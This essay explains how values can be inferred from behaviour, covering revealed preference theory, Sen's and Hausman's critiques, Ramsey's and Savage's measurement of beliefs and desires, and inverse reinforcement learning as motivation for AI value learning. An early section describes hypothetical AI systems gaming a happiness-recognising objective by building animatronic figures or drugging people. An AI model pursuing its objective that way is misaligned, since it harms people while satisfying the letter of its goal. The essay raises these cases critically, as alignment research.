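# Inferring human values from observed behaviour: early AI alignment work and the philosophy behind it

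## The problem of reading values from actions

Inferring human values from observed behaviour means working out what people want, or what matters to them, from what they do. Economists do this when they study purchases, and philosophers have asked what could justify the inference. Since about 2000, AI researchers have asked whether a machine could do it well enough to act on its conclusions. The main difficulty is that beliefs, habits, errors and social rules shape a person's actions as well as values.

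In economics the subject dates from 1938, when Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference in terms of choice, without reference to mental states (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Preferences*, 2006). Deriving a person's preferences from choices alone is now called revealed preference. Philosophers from Frank Ramsey in the 1920s to Donald Davidson and David Lewis in the 1970s worked on interpretation, the task of attributing beliefs and desires to another person. In machine learning, Stuart Russell's *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)* (1998) posed the problem of inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which is to find the goal that an observed agent is pursuing. Writers on advanced AI took up related questions from 2001. The AI writers cited some of the older work, but readers noticed other parallels only later.

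### Five explanations of one choice

Suppose that Ruth, an office worker, stands at a vending machine in the afternoon with money for one snack. She buys crisps (option A) rather than nuts (option B). An observer who wants to know what Ruth values could explain the purchase in at least five ways:

- She likes crisps more than nuts.
- She believes that crisps rarely make her sluggish afterwards, and she is wrong.
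- Her finger slipped and hit the wrong button.
- She had resolved that morning to buy nuts, and gave in to temptation when she saw the crisps.
- Only one packet of nuts was left, a colleague stood behind her, and she thinks it rude to take the last one.

The right way to help Ruth depends on which explanation is true. A friend stocking her desk drawer should buy crisps if she simply likes them. If she has a false belief, the friend should first tell her the facts. If she made a slip, the friend should change nothing, and if she was being polite, a second packet of nuts would solve the problem.

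Politeness makes it especially hard to read people's values directly from their choices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Erna, a dinner guest who can take the last apple in the fruit basket or nothing, and politely takes nothing. If the basket had also held an orange, she would have taken the apple. No fixed ranking of "apple" and "nothing" yields both choices. An observer can make the choices consistent by describing the first option as "the last apple", but only if they already know the rule of manners that Erna follows. Some norms have no visible payoff. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) gives the example of taboos on harmless foods, and argues that theories built on reward or utility have trouble explaining them.

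More observation helps to some extent. If Ruth slipped, she will probably buy nuts tomorrow, and if she was being polite, she will buy them when nobody is waiting. But *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) points out that an observer who has seen only a few actions often cannot settle on one set of preferences. The paper also warns against treating every departure from ideal choice as random error. False beliefs and temptations push behaviour in a consistent direction, so an observer who treats them as noise may infer the wrong preference.

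### Why AI researchers wanted the inference

The obvious alternative, writing down the machine's goal, is hard. Nate Soares explained why in *The Value Learning Problem* (2015), a report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studied the risks of advanced AI. He imagined giving a system far more capable than people the task of curing cancer without harming the patient. That goal doesn't rule out stealing resources or kidnapping people to experiment on them.

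One of Soares's examples was a real proposal from 2001, in which Bill Hibbard suggested training a simple system to recognise happiness from faces, voices and body language, and then building an intelligent system to produce as much of this recognised happiness as possible. Soares objected that the easiest way to score well would be to manufacture vast numbers of small animatronic figures that set off the recogniser. Hibbard later acknowledged the flaw. A programmer could add a rule that the emotions must come from real humans, but the system might then drug people, and a rule against drugs would still leave other ways to set off the recogniser.

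Soares quoted Russell on the general mechanism. When a system optimises an objective that depends on only some of the variables in a situation, it will often push the others to extreme values. If people care about one of those other variables, the result can be very bad, even though the system has done exactly what its objective required.

Ordinary engineering has a milder version of the problem. Abbeel and Ng's *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004) gives the example of a driver, who balances several considerations that may be difficult to weigh against each other exactly in writing. Asking people does not necessarily reveal all their preferences. Dorsa Sadigh, who studies human–robot interaction at Stanford, remarked in Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That’s a Problem* (2020) that people asked what they want from a self-driving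 car would answer "collision avoidance", although they have many other preferences about how it drives.

Behaviour is plentiful. People drive, shop and work all day, and much of this leaves a record. Machine learning also offered an encouraging precedent. Soares noted that nobody can easily write a formal rule for recognising a cat in a video, but programmers can train a system to recognise cats from examples. Perhaps a system could learn goals in a similar way. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell had two more modest uses in mind, which were helping a machine learn a skill from a skilled performer and finding out what a natural system, such as an animal, is optimising.

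Inferring people's values correctly would solve only part of the problem, because a system may have an accurate model of what people want without being built to pursue it. Soares compared this to the way people understand that sexual pleasure evolved because it led to reproduction, but do not conclude that contraception is wrong.

### The basic terms

A preference is a person's ranking of options, such as Ruth's ranking of nuts above crisps. It belongs to someone, unlike the impersonal claim that nuts are better. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022) explains that psychologists take a desire to concern a single object, whereas a preference compares at least two. People have long disputed whether a preference is a state of mind or only a pattern in someone's choices.

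A utility function represents a consistent set of preferences by giving each outcome a number, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes. If Ruth ranks nuts above crisps and crisps above nothing, the numbers 3, 2 and 1 represent her ranking. So do 100, 7 and 0, since only the order matters. No numbers will work for a person who prefers nuts to crisps, crisps to chocolate and chocolate to nuts, because the number for nuts would have to be higher than itself.

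Theorists use gambles to make the gaps between the numbers meaningful. A gamble's expected utility is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. If Ruth is indifferent between crisps for certain and a coin toss that gives her either nuts or nothing, then crisps lie halfway between nothing and nuts on her scale.

Many choices have consequences that unfold over time. For these, AI researchers use a Markov decision process (MDP), a model of sequential choice made of states, actions, transition probabilities, rewards and a discount factor. Ruth's afternoon makes a small one:

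| Part of the model | In Ruth's case |
|---|---|
| States | At the vending machine; a sluggish afternoon; an ordinary afternoon |
| Actions | At the vending machine, buy crisps or buy nuts |
| Transition probabilities | After crisps, a sluggish afternoon has probability 0.5; after nuts, an ordinary afternoon is certain |
| Rewards | Crisps 10, nuts 6, a sluggish afternoon −10, an ordinary afternoon 0 |
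| Discount factor | 0.9, so that a reward one step later counts for nine-tenths as much |

The fourth row is the reward function. It assigns numbers to states or actions, and in the model, the agent maximises the discounted sum of these numbers over time. A reward function scores each step separately, while a utility function usually scores an outcome as a whole. A policy is a rule for what the agent does in every situation. Ruth makes a decision in only one state, so her policy here is either "buy crisps" or "buy nuts".

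With these numbers, nuts are worth 6 to Ruth and crisps are worth 10 − (0.9 × 0.5 × 10) = 5.5, so if she knew the odds and planned perfectly, she would buy nuts. But if she believes the chance of a sluggish afternoon is only 0.1, she values crisps at 10 − (0.9 × 0.1 × 10) = 9.1 and buys them.

Now suppose Ruth knows the true odds and hardly minds feeling sluggish, so the reward for a sluggish afternoon is −2 instead of −10. Crisps are worth 10 − (0.9 × 0.5 × 2) = 9.1, as before. The observer sees the same purchase in both cases, but telling Ruth the true odds would change her mind only in the first case.

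This vocabulary makes the problem precise, but researchers who use it usually also assume that people act, at least approximately, to maximise expected utility. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) criticises AI researchers for often taking this for granted. If Ruth is following a rule about the last packet, it is not obvious that any score for crisps and nuts describes what she is doing.

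### Choice, preference, welfare and moral value

A choice is something a person does, and a preference is how the person ranks the options. Welfare is how well the person's life goes for that person. Moral value concerns what is good or right, taking into account everyone who matters. Discussions of "human values" often fail to distinguish these four things, partly because they coincide in easy cases, such as when Ruth picks the snack she likes, enjoys it, and harms nobody.

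Fanciullo's *On Sense and Preference* describes the traditional view in welfare economics, which is that people choose what they prefer and are better off when they get it. This view lets economists measure both preference and welfare by recording choices. Fanciullo thinks that ease of measurement may be the only reason to accept the view.

The philosopher Daniel Hausman offers a case against reading values from actions. Jill drinks water with dinner although she would prefer wine, because she has promised her husband to stay sober. Her choice and her preference seem to differ, but it is just as natural to say that, given her promise, she preferred water. Fanciullo proposes to resolve this by distinguishing two senses of "preference". A "genuine" preference reflects only what attracts or repels a person, while a "behavioural" preference reflects everything that moves the person to act, including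 duty. A system that observed Jill's dinners could correctly predict that she will choose water but wrongly conclude that she does not like wine.

What people prefer can differ from what is good for them when they care about something other than themselves. Someone may rationally prefer to suffer a harm so that another person does not have to, and getting what they prefer need not make them better off. People also have preferences about justice, tradition and the lives of others, and these affect what they choose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore concludes that preference cannot be tied closely to both choice and welfare. Hausman likewise rejects defining preference in terms of choice, or welfare in terms of preference, though he largely defends economists' use of preferences to explain and predict behaviour.

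Some accounts identify welfare with material conditions such as food, shelter and healthcare, and others with a state of mind such as happiness, rather than with satisfied preferences. Observed choices may still be useful evidence of welfare on these accounts, but an observer would also need evidence about how the choices turned out.

An accurate account of what someone wants does not show that the want is morally worth fulfilling. A person may want a rival to suffer, for example. People's preferences also conflict. Soares asked how a powerful system should resolve such conflicts, and whether it should count children, animals and future people. Observing Ruth more closely would not answer these questions, even if it revealed all her preferences.

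### Imitating a person and improving on a person

A system that learns from Ruth could be designed to do what she would do, or to do better than she would on her behalf. The first is considerably easier, because an imitator only needs to predict her actions. It does not need to represent her reasons for buying crisps, as long as its circumstances resemble those in which it observed her. Abbeel and Ng showed that an imitator may need little information about the expert's goals. Their algorithm inferred a reward function as a step towards performing a task. Its performance came close to the expert's, as measured by the expert's own unknown reward function, even though it might never recover that function.

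Mindermann and Armstrong, in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018), mention three reasons to still want the reward function itself: a system may have to outperform people, work in new environments, or be open to human interpretation. If the office replaces the vending machine with a canteen, a record of which button Ruth presses is of little use, but knowing what she likes and wants to avoid still helps.

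Outperforming people is the most demanding of these. *What is ambitious value learning?*, part of a series of essays on the subject, contrasts matching human performance, which is the most that imitation can achieve, with learning what people care about well enough to exceed it. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, explained why better prediction is not enough to exceed human performance. A perfectly accurate model of a person reproduces everything the person does, including the mistakes. To do better, a system also needs an account of which actions are mistakes, because this determines which parts of the person's behaviour it should keep.

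Suppose Ruth orders nuts for the office every Sunday evening and buys crisps from the vending machine every weekday afternoon. A perfect imitator would do both at the same times. A system trying to improve on Ruth's choices has to decide whether the Sunday order shows what she wants and the afternoon purchases are lapses, or whether on Sundays she misjudges what she will enjoy. It could ask her, but her answer might also depend on the day. If the system overrules her, it could be accused of paternalism. An imitator largely avoids that charge but repeats her errors.

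False beliefs and systematic errors are therefore a much smaller problem for an imitator, which can copy their effects without identifying them. Likewise, if Ruth has no settled view about snacks, an imitator can reproduce her wavering, whereas a system that acts for her has to find or supply a goal. Christiano thought simple models of error had been good enough in narrow domains, where people behave roughly rationally, and that the approach could work for driving from one place to another. He doubted it would work for designing a city or running a company.

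## Preference defined by choice: revealed preference and its critics

In the 1930s, economists explained purchases by saying that people buy whatever gives them the most utility, although many of them doubted that anyone could measure it. Samuelson began his 1938 article on consumer behaviour by listing the assumptions about utility that his predecessors had given up. He argued that once economists stopped believing in utility as a psychological quantity, using it to explain behaviour became circular. For example, they would say that Ruth buys crisps because crisps give her the most utility, and then cite her buying them as the evidence.

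Economists had by then turned to indifference curves, which join combinations of goods that a person ranks equally. Samuelson argued that if introspection can't show how utility behaves, it can't show the shape of these curves either. He found "vestigial traces of the utility concept" in much of the most modern work.

Samuelson proposed to start from prices and quantities, which an observer can record, and to ask what pattern they must follow if the buyer chooses consistently. In 1948 he restated the approach under the name "revealed preference" and showed that, with two goods, enough purchases at enough different prices would trace out a buyer's indifference curves. He was less hostile to utility than his 1938 article suggests, and soon after it he advocated a version of utility theory in which only the order of the utility numbers matters. Hands (2014), in *Paul Samuelson and Revealed Preference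 Theory*, describes revealed preference as a broad framework containing several sharply different theories.

### The weak axiom and a buyer who breaks it

If a buyer chooses a bundle of goods x when another bundle y would have cost no more, economists say that x is revealed preferred to y. The weak axiom of revealed preference is the condition that if x is revealed preferred to a different bundle y, then y is never revealed preferred to x. In symbols, suppose the buyer chooses x at prices p and a different bundle y at prices q, and write p·x for the cost of x at prices p. Under the axiom, if p·y ≤ p·x, then q·x > q·y.

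Ruth now buys snacks for the whole office, on two days with different prices:

| Price of crisps, price of nuts | Cost of 2 crisps and 4 nuts | Cost of 4 crisps and 2 nuts | Ruth buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | 10 | 8 | 2 crisps and 4 nuts |
| 2, 1 | 8 | 10 | 4 crisps and 2 nuts |

Each day she spends 10 on one bundle when the other would have cost 8, so each bundle is revealed preferred to the other.

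No utility function that increases with the amount of each snack can account for both purchases. On the first day, Ruth could have bought 4 crisps and 3 nuts for exactly 10. If she was maximising utility, the 2 crisps and 4 nuts she bought were at least as good as that bundle, and therefore better than 4 crisps and 2 nuts. On the second day, she could have bought 3 crisps and 4 nuts for exactly 10. By the same reasoning, the 4 crisps and 2 nuts she bought must be better than 2 crisps and 4 nuts, which contradicts the first result.

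The argument depends on the assumption that Ruth always prefers more to less. If she were indifferent between all bundles of snacks, any purchases at any prices would fit a utility function that gives every bundle the same number. So even this simple test needs an assumption about what the buyer wants that doesn't come from her receipts.

### Longer cycles and finite data

A buyer can satisfy the weak axiom and still be inconsistent. An example with chocolate as a third good uses three bundles. Bundle A is 1 packet of crisps and 2 packets of nuts, B is 1 packet of nuts and 2 bars of chocolate, and C is 2 packets of crisps and 1 bar of chocolate.

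| Prices of crisps, nuts, chocolate | Cost of A | Cost of B | Cost of C | Ruth buys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 2, 2 | 7 | 6 | 8 | A |
| 2, 3, 2 | 8 | 7 | 6 | B |
| 2, 2, 3 | 6 | 8 | 7 | C |

Ruth buys bundle A when she could have had B, B when she could have had C, and C when she could have had A. No two of these purchases conflict directly, because each time she could afford only one of the other two bundles. But together the three purchases form a cycle, which no ranking can contain.

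In 1950 Hendrik Houthakker proposed the strong axiom, which excludes cycles of any length. As Beck (2024) explains in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, the strong axiom implies a symmetry in demand that also follows from utility theory but not from the weak axiom. If a small rise in the price of nuts leads Ruth to buy more crisps, an equal rise in the price of crisps leads her to buy the same number of extra nuts, provided that someone compensates her each time for the lost purchasing power. Because the strong axiom implies this symmetry, it reproduces everything that utility theory implies about demand. In 1938 Samuelson had written that he could not see that the symmetry mattered much, but after Houthakker's proposal he declared that he had always wanted a theory with the full implications of utility theory.

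These results concerned a buyer's response to every possible set of prices, which nobody observes. Sydney Afriat's 1967 theorem applies to a finite list of purchases. As *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* (Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah, 2024) states it, a continuous and increasing utility function can account for the data if and only if the data contain no revealed preference cycle that includes a strict relation. A relation is strict when the bundle the buyer turned down would have cost less than the one they bought.

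Afriat also showed how to build such a function. For each purchase i, at prices pᵢ, of bundle xᵢ, the economist looks for a utility level uᵢ and a positive number λᵢ, roughly the value to the buyer of one more unit of money. For every pair of purchases these must satisfy

uⱼ ≤ uᵢ + λᵢ pᵢ·(xⱼ − xᵢ).

If the data contain no strict cycle, such numbers exist, and the utility of any bundle x is the smallest of the values uᵢ + λᵢ pᵢ·(x − xᵢ). This function fits the data because, if Ruth could have bought x with the money she spent on xᵢ, the term λᵢ pᵢ·(x − xᵢ) is zero or negative, so the utility of x is at most uᵢ.

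Suppose Ruth's two office purchases had been the other way round. At prices 1 and 2 she buys 4 crisps and 2 nuts, and at prices 2 and 1 she buys 2 crisps and 4 nuts. Each purchase costs 8, and the other bundle would have cost 10. With both λs set to 1, Afriat's conditions require only that the two utility levels differ by no more than 2. The levels could be equal, or either bundle's could be 1 higher, so the purchases are consistent with Ruth being indifferent between the bundles or preferring either one.

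The three functions also lead to different predictions. Suppose a packet of either snack costs 1, Ruth has 6 to spend, and the shop sells half-packets. If the levels are equal, she buys 3 packets of each. If the crisp-heavy bundle is 1 higher, she buys 3.5 packets of crisps and 2.5 of nuts. If the nut-heavy bundle is 1 higher, she buys 2.5 packets of crisps and 3.5 of nuts.

Afriat's method therefore finds a utility function that fits Ruth's purchases, but it may not be the one that describes what she wants. The purchases do settle some comparisons. For instance, she must prefer 4 crisps and 2 nuts to anything that would have cost less than 8 on the day she bought them. More purchases at other prices would settle more. In practice, according to Beck, economists usually choose a family of utility functions, estimate its parameters from observed choices, and use the result to predict choices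 in new situations.

An economist can use these methods without taking a view on what preferences are. Beck distinguishes them from two philosophical claims, which are that economists should accept no evidence except choices and that a preference is nothing more than a pattern of choice. Most of the philosophical dispute is about those claims. To get from Ruth's receipts to a ranking that a friend could act on, an observer would have to assume that:

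- her choices are consistent or inconsistent in themselves, whatever she is trying to do;
- she chooses what she prefers, rather than what she thinks she owes to others;
- she knows what she is buying and what else she could have had;
- her choices are the only evidence the observer needs.

### Consistency and the purpose of a choice

Erna, the polite guest who leaves the last apple but would take it if the basket also held an orange, comes from an example by the economist Amartya Sen. Adding the orange, which she doesn't take, reverses her choice between taking the apple and leaving it. This reversal breaks the weak axiom and most of the other conditions that economists use to define consistent choice, though a host would see nothing odd in it.

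Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, concluded from cases like this that nobody can determine whether a person's choices are consistent without referring to something outside those choices, such as the person's objectives, values or norms. Two statements can contradict each other because of what they mean, but acts such as taking an apple and leaving an apple conflict only in relation to some aim.

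Very different aims can produce the guest's pattern of choices. Someone may want a large slice of cake but avoid taking the largest out of politeness. In an example published by Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa in 1957, a diner orders the cheaper dish from a short menu, but switches to steak on learning that the restaurant also serves frog's legs. The diner doesn't want frog's legs, but infers from their being served that the kitchen is good enough to trust with a steak. An observer who sees only the menus and the orders can't tell whether a diner is making this inference or being polite.

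Ruth may also have violated the weak axiom without making a mistake. On both days she bought more of whichever snack was more expensive. If the snacks were thank-you presents, and she thinks a present should not look cheap, she followed the same rule both times. She might also take a high price as a sign of quality. We cannot tell from the receipts alone whether she made a mistake.

A defender of revealed preference can reconcile the choices with the axiom by counting "the last apple" as a separate option, but such redescription needs a limit. If the observer may draw any distinction, Monday's apple and Tuesday's apple are different options too, and no sequence of choices could violate the axiom. The obvious limit is to count only the differences that guests care about, but what guests care about is part of what the observer is trying to find out.

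### Commitment and social norms

Sen had already argued in *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference* (1973) that even consistent choices can mislead an observer about preferences. He used the prisoner's dilemma, in which two prisoners must each decide, separately, whether to confess. Each gets a shorter sentence by confessing, whatever the other does, but both get shorter sentences if both stay silent than if both confess. Suppose that each prisoner cares only about his own sentence, but both stay silent because they follow a moral code that forbids betrayal. An observer who infers preferences from choices will conclude that each prefers the outcomes of silence. In fact each prefers the shorter sentence he would get by confessing, but the code leads him to act as if he didn't. Both therefore get shorter sentences than if they had acted on their actual preferences.

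In *Rational Fools* (1977), Sen distinguished two ways other people affect someone's choices. Someone acts from sympathy when another person's suffering makes them feel worse and they want it to stop. They act from commitment when they think the suffering is wrong and would act against it even if doing so left them worse off. In one of the essay's examples, two boys find a large apple and a small one. The first invites the second to choose, and the second takes the large apple. The first complains, but admits that he would have taken the small one. The second asks why he is complaining, since he got the apple he would have picked.

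The second boy is reasoning like a revealed preference theorist. He is right that the first boy would have chosen the small apple, but the first boy would have done so out of commitment to good manners, even though he would have liked the large one.

An economist could reply that "preference" should be used in what Fanciullo called its behavioural sense, which counts manners as part of a person's preferences. Beck reports that Hausman takes roughly this view of preferences in economics, so for him nobody with true beliefs chooses against their preferences. But, as with Jill and the wine, a preference ranking in this sense can predict which apple the boy will take without showing which he would like.

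### Choices depend on beliefs

Even if Ruth has no interest in manners or duty, she might buy the wrong snack because she is misinformed. In one of Beck's examples, Sam eats a full spoonful of wasabi because she mistakes it for avocado cream. An observer who concludes that Sam likes wasabi by the spoonful will predict her choices badly and serve her food she dislikes. Standard models of consumer choice usually avoid this problem by assuming that buyers have all the relevant information about what is on sale.

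Hausman (2000), in *Revealed preference, belief, and game theory*, recommended abandoning the notion of revealed preference. He thought its defenders reasonably wanted economic theories to be testable, but wrongly concluded that economists must not refer to subjective states. In *Revealed-Preference Theory* (2011), he argued that economists already treat preferences as subjective states, which determine choices only together with beliefs. He saw nothing wrong with this practice, but thought some distinguished economists had misdescribed it.

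His clearest evidence came from game theory. Each prisoner in Sen's example can choose whether to confess, but neither can choose the outcome, because that also depends on the other prisoner. To explain why self-interested prisoners confess, a game theorist has to say how each ranks the four possible outcomes. If preferences were only patterns of choice, the prisoners would have no preferences between those outcomes, and the game theorist could not give this explanation. Similarly, a voter chooses between ballots but cares who wins, and past ballots help to predict the next one only if they are evidence about the policies or people the voter favours.

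Defining preference as choice also makes it hard to say that preferences cause choices. "She ordered falafel because she prefers vegetarian food" would mean that she ordered it because she orders it. Some philosophers reply that one choice may cause another. On a widely used account of causation, X causes Y if changing X alone would change Y. Beck doubts that this helps. Suppose someone grabs Ruth's hand and pushes it onto the button for nuts. She gets nuts today, but nothing that produces her choices has changed, and tomorrow she will probably buy crisps again. To change tomorrow's purchase, someone would have to change what she likes or believes.

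The difference also matters for prediction. Beck considers a woman who drinks coffee on ordinary days but tea before an important meeting, to keep her nerves down. An observer who has seen her only on ordinary days can accurately describe all of those choices with a utility function that always ranks coffee above tea. But the function is wrong about what produces her choices, so it incorrectly predicts that she will drink coffee before her next important meeting.

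*In defence of revealed preference theory* (Thoma 2020) concedes part of Hausman's argument. Thoma accepts that economists must take account of beliefs when they describe a person's options, so that Sam's option was "eating what she takes to be avocado cream". But she thinks economists can still treat a preference as a pattern in the choices between options, once they have described those options correctly. As Beck reports her proposal, the description of an option should include any feature that would change the person's choice if the person believed it was present. Beck objects that these are simply the features the person cares about, so the economist is still relying on information about motives.

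Thoma could answer that an economist can find those features by experiment, changing what people believe about an option and seeing whether they switch. That seems possible, but only if the economist can find out what people believe. The economist can't infer beliefs from choices without already knowing people's preferences. The philosophers of interpretation tried to solve this problem by inferring beliefs and preferences together.

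### Choice-only economics and the person who wants to help

Gul and Pesendorfer's *The Case for Mindless Economics* (2005) is the best-known defence of using choices alone. It responded to economists who wanted to use evidence from psychology and brain scans. Gul and Pesendorfer argued that economic models exist to explain choices, so other kinds of evidence can neither confirm nor refute them. In their view, observing more choices will show which of two models is better if they predict different choices, and economists have no reason to care about the difference if they never do. They wrote that "utility maximization" and "choice" are synonymous in the standard approach.

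The blog post *A Verdict on Mindless Economics* is critical of this argument but agrees that findings in one field can't contradict another field that is about something else, just as no discovery about cats could disprove a theorem about prime numbers. The dispute is over whether economics and psychology are about different things. *How mindless is standard economics really?* argues that economists already make meaningful use of evidence other than choices, because standard economic theory has content that no general procedure for observing choices can reveal. Hausman's point about games supports this, since game theorists routinely rely on rankings of outcomes that no player can choose.

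Even if Gul and Pesendorfer are right about economics, it doesn't follow that choice data are enough for someone who wants to benefit the chooser. A shopkeeper deciding how many packets of crisps to stock can ignore whether Ruth buys them because she misjudges the odds of a sluggish afternoon, but a friend deciding whether to say something to her has to consider it.

Gul and Pesendorfer have a good answer to this particular case, which is that the friend can tell Ruth the true odds and watch what she buys. But if she switches to nuts, the friend will conclude that nuts were better for her all along, and so will be treating her informed choice as a better guide than her uninformed one. That assumption is very plausible, but the purchases show only that she bought crisps before and nuts afterwards.

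Temptation is harder, because Ruth may have all the information she needs when she buys crisps on weekdays after ordering nuts on Sunday. In a 2001 model of temptation and self-control, Gul and Pesendorfer studied people who prefer to have fewer options. If Ruth would pay to have the crisps taken out of the machine, that choice is evidence that they tempt her. The friend still has to decide whether to act on that preference or on the one she has when she is hungry at four o'clock. Psychologists have also found that people sometimes reverse their ranking of two options when asked about them in a different way, and then there may be no single ranking for the friend to serve.

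*The Idea of Neuroeconomics*, Gul's talk with Pesendorfer, lists as one of their opponents' principles that welfare economics can't rest on behaviour, because behaviour and well-being are distinct. Gul and Pesendorfer themselves call an option better for a person, in a technical sense, if the person would choose it, and they did not think it was an economist's job to improve people's goals. Their definition makes the link between choice and welfare true by definition, so it can't reassure a friend who wonders whether crisps are good for Ruth in the ordinary sense.

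Their position does give the friend a reason for caution, because an outsider who may dismiss some of Ruth's choices as mistakes can easily pick which ones based on personal opinions about snacks. Economists who study welfare when people make errors have looked for rules that limit this discretion. A friend who buys whatever Ruth buys needs no such rule, but will keep bringing her crisps even if she wishes she could stop eating them.

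## Inferring beliefs and desires together: Ramsey, Davidson and Lewis

An observer who knows neither what Ruth believes nor what she wants has to infer both from her choices. If she walks into the rain without a coat, she may think it is dry outside, or she may like getting wet. Hausman based his case against revealed preference on this dependence of choice on belief.

Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge mathematician and philosopher, worked out how to measure beliefs and desires together in "Truth and Probability", an essay he wrote in 1926. It appeared in 1931, after his death.

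### Ramsey's method

Ramsey assumed that people choose whatever has the highest expected utility according to their own beliefs. He thought money bets, the obvious way to measure how strongly someone believes something, were too crude. An extra pound matters less to a rich person than to a poor one, and some people enjoy gambling while others avoid it. He therefore needed to measure a person's utilities before he knew any of their probabilities.

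He began with what he called an ethically neutral proposition, meaning one whose truth makes no difference to the person in itself. For Ruth, this might be the proposition that a certain coin will land heads. The observer offers her a choice between two gambles:

- nuts if the coin lands heads, and nothing if it lands tails;
- nothing if the coin lands heads, and nuts if it lands tails.

If Ruth prefers nuts to nothing but doesn't care which gamble she gets, she must believe to degree one half that the coin will land heads. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Frank Ramsey* include the derivation. Write b for her degree of belief in heads and u for her utilities. Her indifference means that

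b·u(nuts) + (1 − b)·u(nothing) = b·u(nothing) + (1 − b)·u(nuts),

which simplifies to (2b − 1)(u(nuts) − u(nothing)) = 0. The two utilities differ, so b = ½.

The observer can now use the coin to measure utilities. The zero and the unit are arbitrary, so the observer can assign 0 to no snack with an ordinary afternoon and 10 to crisps with an ordinary afternoon. Anything Ruth finds exactly as good as a coin toss between those two is worth 5, and the observer can keep halving the gaps as needed. Suppose that nuts with an ordinary afternoon turn out to be worth 6, and crisps with a sluggish afternoon only 1.

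Finally, the observer can measure Ruth's other beliefs. Buying crisps from the machine is a gamble with a utility of 1 for her if she becomes sluggish and 10 if she doesn't. The observer looks for something Ruth finds exactly as good as this gamble. If its utility is 9.1, her degree of belief b that she will become sluggish satisfies 1·b + 10(1 − b) = 9.1, so b = 0.1. If crisps with a sluggish afternoon had a utility of 8.2 instead of 1, the same 9.1 would mean that b = 0.5.

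These are the two versions of Ruth from the Markov decision process example, who make the same purchase for different reasons. We can use Ramsey's method to distinguish them by offering one more choice, between nuts with an ordinary afternoon and a coin toss that decides whether her crisps come with a sluggish afternoon or an ordinary one. The Ruth who hates feeling sluggish values the toss at 5.5 and takes the nuts, while the Ruth who hardly minds values it at 9.1 and takes the toss.

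Nobody can guarantee Ruth a sluggish afternoon on the toss of a coin, so Ramsey imagined an experimenter who had the power of the Almighty and had convinced the subject of it. He also knew that people don't always maximise expected utility, but he thought the assumption that they do could still be useful, just as Newtonian mechanics is useful even though physicists know it is false.

Even a coin landing heads may not be ethically neutral, because some people feel that heads is lucky. In the 1950s, the philosopher Donald Davidson tested a version of Ramsey's method with Patrick Suppes and Sidney Siegel, using a die with nonsense syllables on its faces to avoid such associations. Elliott's *Ramsey without Ethical Neutrality* later gave a version of Ramsey's theory that does not need ethically neutral propositions.

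### Savage's theorem and Mr Smith's bets

The statistician Leonard Savage removed the need for a special coin in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). He listed conditions on a person's preferences among acts, where an act specifies a consequence for every possible state of the world. He proved that anyone whose preferences meet these conditions chooses as if maximising expected utility, with a single set of probabilities and a utility function that is fixed apart from its zero and unit. An observer can infer the probabilities from bets. If Ruth would rather bet on rain than on dry weather for the same prize, she thinks rain is more likely. One of Savage's conditions is that she makes the same choice whatever the prize.

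To infer beliefs from bets in this way, an observer has to assume that a prize is worth the same to the person in every state. The economist Robert Aumann questioned this assumption in his *Letter from Robert Aumann to Leonard Savage, 8 January 1971*, which became public in 1987. His example was a man whose wife is gravely ill. *Do bets reveal beliefs?* (Baccelli, 2015) develops several versions of this example.

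In one of them, Mrs Smith needs an operation that will cure or kill her. Mr Smith, a surgeon, thinks the chances are even. If she dies, he will enjoy everything half as much, so a dollar will be worth half as much to him. A bet that pays x dollars if she lives and y dollars if she dies therefore has an expected utility of ½·x + ½·½·y, or x/2 + y/4. So he is indifferent between winning 50 dollars if she lives and winning 100 dollars if she dies. An observer using Savage's method will conclude that he thinks she is twice as likely to live as to die.

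At least three descriptions of Mr Smith fit all of his bets:

| His probability that she lives | Utility of a dollar if she lives | Utility of a dollar if she dies | Weight of a dollar in his bets (lives, dies) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2, 1/4 |
| 2/3 | 1 | 1 | 2/3, 1/3 |
| 4/5 | 1 | 2 | 4/5, 2/5 |

Each weight in the last column is the probability multiplied by the corresponding utility. In every row, a dollar counts twice as much if she lives, so Mr Smith would rank all possible bets in the same order whichever row described him. The third row would describe a man who expects to need money more as a widower.

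Tsakas (2025), in *Belief identification by proxy*, states the general result that even a complete record of a person's preferences among bets does not determine the person's beliefs. A bet f that pays f(s) in state s has expected utility Σ μ(s)·uₛ(f(s)), where μ(s) is the person's probability for state s and uₛ is their utility function in that state. An observer can replace μ with any other probabilities μ̃, as long as none is zero, and multiply each uₛ by μ(s)/μ̃(s). Every bet keeps the same expected utility, so the person's preferences fit either set of probabilities.

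The error can be extreme. If Mr Smith would be so devastated by his wife's death that no amount of money would matter to him, he will never give up anything for a bet that pays only if she dies. As Baccelli points out, an observer using Savage's method will conclude that Mr Smith thinks her death is impossible, when he actually thinks it has a 50% chance.

Savage suggested describing the consequences more fully, for example as "50 dollars and she has died" instead of "50 dollars". But his theorem requires preferences over every combination of states and consequences, including acts that lead to "50 dollars and she has lived" even in the state where she dies. Baccelli objects that infinitely many of these acts are impossible. Savage acknowledged the problem was serious and told Aumann, "I am willing to live with it until something better comes along".

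An insurer who only wants to know which policies Mr Smith will buy doesn't need to know which row of the table is correct either, because all three lead to the same predictions. But Mrs Smith does need to know if she wants her husband's expert opinion before deciding whether to have the operation.

Tsakas proposes a way round the problem, using the example of a woman whose paralysed husband may or may not recover. She would value money more if he recovered, so her bets on his recovery are misleading. But suppose he enters a trial that gives him a new drug or a placebo, each with a 50% chance. Once she knows whether he has recovered, she has no reason to care which he took. Her bets on which he took should therefore reveal her beliefs.

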